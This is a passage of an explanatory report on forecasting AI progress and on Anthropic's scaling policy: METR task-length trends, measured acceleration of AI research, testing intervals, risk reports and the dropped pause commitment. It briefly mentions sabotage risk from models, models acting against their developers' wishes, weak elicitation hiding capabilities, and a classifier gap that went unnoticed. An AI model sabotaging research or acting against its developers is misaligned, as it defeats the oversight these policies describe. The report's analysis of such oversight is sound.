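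The semiconductor industry's roadmap underestimated the pace of progress in the 1990s, when chipmakers went from introducing a new generation every three years to one every two and reached several targets early. The 2001 edition projected processor clock speeds of almost 29 gigahertz for 2016, but heat had stopped the increase long before then, and fast desktop processors that year ran at about 4 gigahertz. The 2013 edition discussed how factories would move from silicon wafers 300 millimeters across to 450-millimeter ones, but the industry later abandoned that change.

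The roadmap's accuracy is hard to judge because it was partly meant to make its own figures come true. The 2013 edition describes itself as "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should focus. A new generation of chips needs new machines, chemicals and design software, and none of these is much use without the others. A shared date allowed each supplier to prepare its part in time, and if they all succeeded, the target looked like an accurate forecast.

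Competition gave companies a reason to beat the dates in the chip industry's roadmap, since a company that did could sell better chips than its rivals. Nobody can say how much progress the roadmap caused, because there was no chip industry without a roadmap to compare against. The technologies that arrived early at least show that the roadmap did not hold companies to its schedule.

The 2015 edition was the last, according to the trade publication HPCwire. In 2016 the engineering association IEEE started a successor, the *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems*, also with a 15-year horizon. It describes itself as a set of predictions intended to help coordinate research, manufacturing and supply, so it still combines forecasting and coordination.

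An AI lab could easily copy the chipmakers' color coding to separate goals its engineers know how to meet from those that need a discovery. The coordination would be harder to copy, because chipmakers agreed on physical measurements and depended on many of the same suppliers, while AI labs compete over abilities they have trouble even defining. A lab that announces a date for a new ability may encourage its own staff and worry its rivals, but it can't rely on suppliers to provide the missing idea.

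### Which errors ruin a plan

Forecasting the wrong amount is usually the easiest error to survive, provided the organization can adjust the quantity. If a lab builds its data center in two halves and demand is 20 percent lower than expected, it can make the second half smaller. If it has already paid for the whole site, a fifth of it sits idle, which is expensive, but the rest still earns money.

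Errors of direction do the most damage to long commitments. If customers no longer want computing from data centers, waiting or building less will not solve the problem, and the lab may owe payments on the power contract for years. It can reduce the damage by choosing assets that others would want, such as a grid connection in a good location, which may keep its value even if the lab's chips do not.

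Timing errors are the most common danger in plans with long lead times. If demand arrives two years late, the lab has to pay for an idle site in the meantime, which could bankrupt a company with large debts even if the rest of its forecast was right. For safety work, it is worse when a model arrives early. Suppose a lab needs 18 months to install protections against theft of a dangerous model and expects to have such a model in 24 months. If the model is ready in 17, the lab will have it before the protections are finished. Fye and colleagues would still count this forecast as a success, because the seven-month error is within 30 percent of the 24 months forecast. The lab therefore needs to start earlier than its forecast suggests or be willing to delay the model.

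### Forecasting from similar past cases

Planners can correct some of these errors by starting from the record of similar projects instead of the details of their own, a method Flyvbjerg calls reference class forecasting. They collect comparable past cases, list how far each missed its estimate, and use those misses to set a reserve that fits the level of risk the organization will accept.

Suppose the lab's engineers estimate 24 months for the new data center, and the lab finds ten similar buildings that overran their estimates by 0, 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 40, 60 and 100 percent. Eight of the ten overran by no more than 40 percent, so for an 80 percent chance of finishing by the date it promises, the lab should allow almost 34 months (24 × 1.4). The 30 months it promised its customer allows for a 25 percent overrun, which would have been enough for only seven of the ten.

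This method helps because the old overruns include problems that nobody thought to include in the original plans. It also bases the range on past results instead of the planner's confidence, and finance chiefs tend to make confidence-based ranges too narrow. But someone still has to decide which cases are similar. If the three most delayed buildings were for other kinds of computer, leaving them out could change the forecast by months, and a manager who wants an early date has a reason to do so.

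When an event has no similar cases, the historical record limits estimates of its probability only very loosely. In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues' participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. The proliferation specialists said 5 percent on average and the others 13 percent. Nobody had used one since 1945. A constant yearly risk of 5.6 percent would still have left a 1-in-20 chance of no attack in those 52 years, and it implies a 44 percent chance of an attack in the next ten. The record was therefore consistent with ten-year estimates from almost zero to 44 percent, including both groups' averages. The ten years passed without an attack, which favors the specialists' estimate only slightly, because both groups thought an attack was unlikely.

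A lab can still divide an unfamiliar plan into parts and estimate the ordinary ones from past cases. Many companies have constructed large buildings, waited for grid connections and received chips late. But no company has yet had AI take over all of its research, so a lab has no past cases from which to estimate when that will happen or how quickly its other plans would then go out of date.

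## How accurate forecasts of AI capabilities have been

For several years, forecasters have made predictions about AI models with specific dates, and many of those dates have passed. Most of the predictions were made between a few months and three years in advance. Progress was usually, but not always, faster than the forecasters expected.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants were 80 experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war, and 89 "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, at most about three years after the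 forecasts. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that language models later achieved on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, surprised them even more.

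| What AI systems achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters' MATH prediction has a squared-error score of 0.82 and the experts' has 0.62, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (certain and wrong). An uninformed guess of 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

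All four forecasts in the table were too low because language models improved faster than expected, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. A lab's plan can go wrong in the same way if its forecasts for coding, biology and hacking all assume slow progress in language models.

The Forecasting Research Institute says it has since assembled a panel of 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, who make new forecasts roughly every month. A panel like this can separate the error of starting with the wrong view from the error of changing it too slowly when new models appear, while a single tournament combines the two. Changing views too slowly matters more for a lab that reviews its plan every quarter.

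### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The best-known recent forecast erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group graded its predictions for 2025 early the following year, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the measurable ones at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. A few months later, the group put it at 70 to 90 percent.

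An event that the scenario places in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen in about May 2028 at 65 percent of the predicted pace, or between the summer of 2027 and early 2028 at 70 to 90 percent. These dates assume that the ratio stays the same, which is doubtful because progress in the scenario speeds up as AI begins to help with research.

The authors also changed their forecasts of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading lab does, but much faster and more cheaply. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had taken a more cautious view, three of the authors moved their median dates later during 2025, and two of them moved theirs earlier in the first quarter of 2026. A lab that rewrote its plans after each change would have postponed its safety work one year and rushed it the next,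 even though the work's lead time had not changed. Production planners call this problem "nervousness".

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 was out of date within two months. On January 14, Cotra predicted the length of task, in human working time, that METR would estimate the best model could complete. The best model then stood at about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 by December (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra gave a median of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated task length of about 12 hours.

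Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or one work week. This result reached the top of Cotra's range more than a month before the forecast's end date. METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is approximate. If task length doubles every four months, growth from 24 hours to 40 takes about three months, so models probably passed 24 hours in about August. Cotra's forecast was about 40 percent too low and about four months too late.

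Forecasters have also sometimes been wrong about the direction of a trend. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted that open-source models would become less important, but two years later they had not. A lab that relied on this prediction would have underestimated how many competitors could offer similar models cheaply.

A planner cannot correct these forecasts by assuming progress will always be faster than forecast, because that rule would have made *AI 2027* even less accurate about 2025. Forecasters also choose which of their forecasts to grade in public, so the record may leave out some of the worst.

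### Why training loss is easier to predict than task performance

Labs can predict a model's training loss fairly well before they train it. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats it as a measure of compression, since a program that predicts text well can also store that text in less space. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants labs to use training loss as a shared measure of progress.

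Loss is predictable partly because it averages a huge number of small predictions, so luck on any one hardly matters. It also tends to fall smoothly as a lab uses more data and computing power. A lab can train several small models, draw a curve through their losses and extend the curve to predict the loss of a large model. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text.

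A small error in forecasting a model's accuracy on single steps can produce a large error in forecasting its success on long tasks. If a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will finish the task 36.4 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish it 60.5 percent of the time. In this example, a lab whose per-step forecast is wrong by one percentage point will be wrong about the whole task by about 24 points.

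In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed attempts to predict larger models' task performance from smaller models. They found a predictable trend in only 39 percent of cases, and small changes to an experiment could change the pattern completely.

Training after the first stage, pretraining, adds another source of forecasting error. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A planner who knew only the losses would have expected the two models to be equally capable.

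Researchers can predict some of the gains from reinforcement learning. In 2025, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the early part of a long training run and used it to predict the model's later scores. Such predictions can help a lab decide whether to continue a run. But they were made after training had begun, and they covered only the kind of problem the model was being trained on. It is much harder to forecast whether a lab's next model will be able to design a weapon.

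Even loss is difficult to forecast by date, because it depends on how much a lab spends and what its researchers discover. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models on a fixed set of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Someone who extended the earlier trend at the start of 2026 would have had more than three years of steady data, but would have underestimated the rate of decline after February by a factor of about seven.

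### How METR measures task length

METR calculates a model's task length by fitting a curve to its results, on the assumption that the model succeeds less often as tasks get longer. A curve of this kind has the form

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b),

where P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's task-length measure and b sets how quickly success falls off. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

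The reported figure depends heavily on the 50 percent standard. If a model has a task length of 40 hours and b is 1, it would succeed on 80 percent of ten-hour tasks, but it would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about 24 minutes. A lab deciding whether the model could help an attacker who can try repeatedly might use the 40-hour figure. If the lab is deciding whether to let the model run a power station, even the 24-minute figure may be too long, because a 99 percent success rate may be too low.

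According to Cotra, the length of tasks that leading models can complete doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. The pace has been faster since then. Faisal reports that METR's previous chart showed task length doubling about every four months, and that its update of November 20, 2026 shows it doubling about every 3.6 months. In the title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

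Estimates of how long a task AI models can complete are uncertain partly because there are few long tasks to test them on. In a note on modeling assumptions, METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none over 30 hours. METR says the resulting uncertainty is often a factor of two in both directions. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If task length doubles every four months, models take more than 14 months to cross that interval. The November update added much longer tasks.

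The human times are uncertain too, because some attempts fail and nobody has completed some of the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for this. The task lengths could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's task length doubles and the ratios between models stay the same, so the doubling time does too. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, because their speed would make the longest tasks look shorter than they are.

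*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth may have come from models moving quickly through this range. Models are now past it, and difficulty rises more steadily with length for longer tasks.

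The bigger question for planners is whether METR's tasks resemble real work, because its main trend relies heavily on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, for the update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

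Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projected task lengths with internal OpenAI and Google data on work that employees gave to AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the projections are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if task length doubles every four months and 35 months if it doubles every seven. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, so the real delay could be longer. The projections are extrapolated from a general index of capability, so they are less reliable than METR's direct measurements. Still, a lab should not assume that a model with a 40-hour task length can replace an employee for a week.

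### METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate is based on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

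The choice of method affects the estimate about as much as statistical error does. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. A lab that expected to reach a given capability level in 12 months at the old pace would reach it in about 11 months at 1.1 times that pace, six months at 1.9 times and four months at 2.9 times.

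METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

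The estimate was another surprise for some forecasters. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz adds that the estimate puts Anthropic several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario therefore overestimated benchmark progress in 2025 but may have predicted AI's acceleration of research too late. Planners can't infer from an error in one of its predictions which way another will be wrong.

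### How quickly the forecasts diverge

If a quantity doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. The length of tasks that AI models can complete has doubled about every seven months over the long run, and about every four months more recently. The table starts with a model that can complete tasks of one work week.

| Months ahead | Task length if it doubles every 7 months | Task length if it doubles every 4 months | Higher figure divided by lower |
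|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 weeks | 2.8 weeks | 1.6 |
| 12 | 3.3 weeks | 8 weeks | 2.4 |
| 24 | 11 weeks | 64 weeks | 5.9 |

The gap between the two forecasts doubles about every nine months. At six months, the predicted models are similar. At 24 months, the model can do a project lasting less than three months under one forecast and more than a year's work under the other.

Uncertainty about today's models adds to this. If the true starting point could be anywhere from half to twice the measured one, the highest possible value is four times the lowest. The growth forecasts do not differ by that much until about 19 months ahead, so for plans that look a year ahead, a lab may gain more from testing its current models better than from arguing about the doubling time.

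### When the doubling time changes

The table uses a constant doubling time, but the doubling time has already become shorter. The next table starts with a doubling time of four months, and every doubling then takes 10 percent less time than the last, or 10 percent more.

| Months ahead | Each doubling takes 10% longer | Constant doubling time | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
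| 6 | 2.8 times | 2.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 12 | 6.7 times | 8 times | 10 times |
| 24 | 31 times | 64 times | about 415 times |

The three paths are nearly the same after six months, so a lab cannot tell which one it is on from half a year of data, especially when its measurements may be off by a factor of two. By the time the difference is obvious, a two-year plan based on the wrong path is badly out of date. The accelerating path also cannot continue forever. Its doublings take 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24, and so on, so even infinitely many would take only 40 months in total. Something would have to slow it down before then, such as a shortage of chips or the time experiments take.

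Researchers disagree about how soon that would happen. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backward from METR's estimate. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, and the supply of computing power stays the same, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor. AI would then have to multiply researchers' work by between four and nine. Cotra raises this to about ten, because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

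Anthropic's staff have informally reported a multiplier of about 12, which fits, though people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. If the multiplier keeps growing as models improve, Cotra's simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts part of this argument. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. The twofold speed-up is evidence against the view that a lack of computing power for experiments would stop AI from helping much. The shortage could still become serious later, when AI researchers have far more ideas than they can test. Part of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for a time and may not do so again.

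Planners do not have to settle this dispute, but they should not reduce it to a single average doubling time. If progress is about to either slow down or accelerate sharply, a forecast halfway between the two describes an outcome that neither side expects.

### When a forecast can still guide a decision

Whether a wide forecast is useful depends on the decision and its lead time. Suppose a lab wants better protection against theft in place before its models can complete four-week tasks. If the models start at one-week tasks, the length of task they can complete must double twice, which would take 8 months on the fast forecast and 14 on the slow one.

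| Time needed to install the protection | Fast forecast (8 months) | Slow forecast (14 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Can wait 2 months | Can wait 8 months |
| 12 months | Already 4 months late | Can wait 2 months |
| 18 months | Already 10 months late | Already 4 months late |

On either forecast, the lab can wait until the next monthly review if the work takes six months, but should start now and prepare to delay the model if it takes 18. The forecasts lead to different decisions today only if the work takes between 8 and 14 months. In that case, starting now is probably better, because starting two months too early usually does less harm than being four months late.

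Measurement error makes this range wider. If today's true task length could be anywhere from half to twice the measured one, the models could reach four weeks in 4 to 21 months. An 18-month project could then finish in time, but only if the starting point is low and growth is slow. The lab should also check that the threshold refers to the right kind of task. If the danger depends more on judgment than on coding, METR's main trend may give a date that is much too early.

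The forecasts become hard to use for predicting the amount of growth after about a year. A customer-service department might be able to plan for task length growing 3.3 to 8 times in one year, but would struggle to plan for 11 to 64 times in two. The forecasts remain informative about timing and direction for longer, since even the slow one implies more than tenfold growth in two years. A lab may be able to predict that its models will pass a threshold before a two-year project is finished, even if it cannot predict the quarter.

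## How often scaling policies require new tests and reports

A lab can decide in advance how it will respond to a dangerous ability, even if it cannot predict when its models will gain it. Many scaling policies do this through if-then commitments, which tie safeguards to abilities instead of dates, so the safeguards are required sooner if progress is fast. For example, a lab might promise that if a model can help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, it will have certain protections in place before releasing the model.

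Time still matters because a lab needs months to build some protections. It can keep its promise only if it tests often enough to get sufficient warning.

### Anthropic's first testing schedule

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined levels of model ability and the protections each required. GovAI explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before its models reached the next level.

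Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and whenever their effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods. A lab that triples its computing power and makes its methods three times as efficient increases its effective compute ninefold.

The policy also called for a sixfold buffer. The tests should raise the alarm while a model still had only a sixth of the effective compute at which it might become dangerous. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a lab uses up a buffer of size b in

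12 × ln(b) ÷ ln(g) months.

The lab may not get all of that time as warning. If a model falls just short of the alarm level in one round of tests, the lab will not learn that its models have passed that level until the next round. The shortest possible warning is therefore the time it takes to use up the buffer minus the time between tests.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives ninefold yearly growth as an example of ordinary progress and 81-fold yearly growth as an example of twice that rate. The table applies both rates to the sixfold buffer.

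| | Ninefold growth a year | 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time to use up the buffer | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Shortest warning, testing every 3 months | 6.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Shortest warning, testing every 6 months | 3.8 months | None |

At the faster rate, a lab that tests every six months could pass the dangerous level about a month before its next test. Testing after every fourfold increase avoids this, because the tests come sooner when progress speeds up. The lab then always has at least a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) left before the dangerous level when it tests, but growth of 81-fold a year would use that up in about a month.

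### Why Anthropic moved from three months to six

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several instances in which it hadn't followed the policy exactly. It had finished its most recent tests three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said the extra days had produced better tests, and it extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, so that testers don't mistake a poor attempt for a lack of ability.

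Some of the tests had left out basic elicitation methods, such as asking the model to reason step by step or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Such omissions can make a model look much safer than it is. If a model solves a task 30 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97 percent chance of at least one success, which a test that allows only one attempt would not show.

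A three-day delay would be a weak reason on its own for doubling the interval. Anthropic's stronger reason was that the three-month schedule made its teams run tests often instead of making the tests more thorough and improving their methods. But this is the company's own account, and it had an interest in loosening a rule it had just broken. More staff might also have solved the problem. The experience is good evidence that one company found three months too short in 2024, but a lab that has since automated much of its testing might easily meet a three-month schedule.

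The buffer was a bigger problem than the deadline. In one area of risk, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. It admitted that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", and it had relied on rough ones. The new policy dropped the figure of six and called for informal estimates of how further training and research would change a model's abilities.

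This admission undermines the arithmetic in the table, because estimating how long a buffer will last requires knowing how much more compute would make a model dangerous. Researchers who tried to predict larger models' task performance from smaller ones found a predictable trend in only 39 percent of cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". A sudden jump could take a model past any buffer between two tests, so a lab that cannot rule one out has a reason to test more often, or to install protections before test results require them.

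By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for AI research ability. It determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. It had promised such reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, because it considered the judgment of whether a model had crossed the threshold too subjective to rely on alone.

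### Reports every three to six months

Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) requires the company to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, whether or not it has just released a model. New models can also require an analysis between reports. If Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. In the July version, this rule covers risks from automated research and from models that might act against their developers' wishes in high-stakes settings.

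A lab can use a model for its own research for months before releasing it. The rule about internal models covers this period, which a policy based on releases would miss. But the 30 days begin when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, not when its staff start using the model. A lab that takes two months to assess a model could therefore publish its analysis three months after it starts using the model without breaking the rule.

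Since July, Anthropic has also been allowed to end a risk report's coverage of its models and activities up to 30 days before publication. It made this change so that its staff would not have to add recent developments at short notice. If the next report comes six months later, the information readers have just before then may be seven months old. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 3.4 times in seven months.

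The first two reports appeared in February and August 2026, close to the six-month maximum. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the second report, says it was published on August 14 and is 186 pages long. Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less confidence, partly because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. If every new model passes a test, repeating it more often cannot show how close the next model is to a threshold.

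Anthropic also disclosed that a gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The gap lasted longer than the maximum time between reports, which suggests that regular reports are a poor way to find such faults. Continuous checks on the classifiers would probably help more than more frequent reports.

Outside review adds another delay. METR (2026) published its review of the February report's section on automated research on May 8, more than two months after the report. The August report covered Anthropic's models up to July 15. METR published its review of the same section in that report on November 5, twelve weeks after the report's publication and just over 16 weeks after the July cutoff. Four days later, Anthropic issued safety documentation for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2.

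Under its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days when a full review is required, but METR's experience suggests that a careful review can take much longer. If Anthropic published a report every three months and reviewers took twelve weeks, each review would appear just before the next report replaced the one reviewed. Reviewers could still influence the following report, but the public would seldom have an outside opinion of the models then in use.

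### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

The 2026 rewrite also removed the promise to pause. Anthropic had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

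Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. If one developer stops to install protections while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. The company said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. One of its executives told TIME, in a remark reported by Semafor, that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

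Anthropic replaced the promise with narrower ones that depend on its competitors. They concern highly capable models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, delaying if necessary.

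Anthropic worries most about a case in which two rivals are about to build highly capable models and only one has strong protections. Neither promise to delay applies in that case, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all careful. Even if one did apply, Anthropic might not know, because it says it will often lack the information to tell. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the choice to its managers at the time.

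Whether this is a serious loss depends on how much the original promise was worth. Anthropic could always revise its policy, so it could have removed the pause commitment whenever a pause became expensive, and the 2026 version may only have made public what the company would have done anyway. But a public promise to pause makes it more embarrassing to continue without the protections than a promise to reconsider does, and it gives employees something to cite when they argue with their managers.

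The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that any lab will follow its thresholds to the letter. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he expects that if a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the lab will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it, and that if a model is obviously risky but falls short, the lab will act as if it had crossed. He would still like labs to honor a threshold when they think a case should not count, because a commitment that applies only when the lab agrees with it adds little to the lab's judgment.

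Anthropic's reply is that early thresholds can be badly designed. In 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic reason for stronger protections, because it concluded that the levels it first chose were not dangerous enough to need them. Pausing for a harmless model would have been costly and might have made people less willing to accept thresholds. Outsiders have trouble telling this kind of correction from the kind Mowshowitz predicts, since in both cases a lab relaxes a rule and gives a technical reason.

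On May 14, 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees with special access, from the attackers that one of its security standards had to stop. Eight days later, it applied that standard for the first time. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers the standard addressed did not depend much on theft by insiders. The argument may be correct, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year before the deadline.

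### A threshold met by expectation

Most thresholds in scaling policies depend on what a model can already do, but Anthropic's threshold for automated research can also depend on what the company expects. It applies if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also applies if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the previous rate, plausibly in large part because AI is automating the research, and the trend seems likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues.

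Anthropic compares the rate of progress with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models without such help. The company admitted that its threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February 2026, the threshold was whether a model could compress two years of 2018 to 2024 progress into one. In April, the company clarified that it meant the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of its researchers, since twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress. In July, it decided that the threshold would not apply if progress was constant or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI.

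The August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) says that METR used figures in the private version of the report to calculate an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

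The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. METR's later estimate of 1.9 had a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so a lab with the same evidence could have been on either side of the threshold. Cotra read the same METR findings in early November and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

The company's position changed in just over two weeks. In late October, it filed to sell shares to the public and warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had already happened, and by then it was also saying that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced in another amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not on "what we have observed from current models".

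In the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the documentation covers one model, while the filing covers the expected pace of the company's research overall. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review if a heavily redacted risk report covers a highly capable model, but it is unclear whether any particular model counts as highly capable when the company's overall pace meets the threshold.

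A trigger based on expected acceleration can give a lab more time to prepare. Benchmark scores improve only after researchers have built better models, so a lab that waits for two years of faster improvement will learn about the acceleration long after it began. For example, a lab might need nine months to build a system that records and checks everything its AI researchers do. If it expects research to speed up sharply in a year, it can start now and finish in time. If it waits until it has measured the change, its researchers will work at the new speed for at least nine months without the system.

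The disadvantage is that outsiders can't easily check an expectation. Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. Its forecasts for future models were among the evidence that METR could not publish. A forward-looking trigger also gives a lab room to delay, because managers who don't want to act can say they expect progress to slow down. Anthropic instead declared the threshold met before it had observed the doubling, but days after an outside report had put the acceleration at about that level.

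Anthropic did not have to pause after declaring the threshold met, but several planned measures became relevant, including unusual research projects on security, thorough records of AI development and systematic tests of its models' behavior. The policy sets no deadline for completing them once the threshold applies, although the company's safety roadmap dates some of the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as saying that the company will not slow down alone and that its business will lose to rivals if AI does not speed up its research. If that reading is right, the company is trying to achieve what the threshold measures, which gives outsiders a good reason to want to see the forecasts.

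### Other labs and the law

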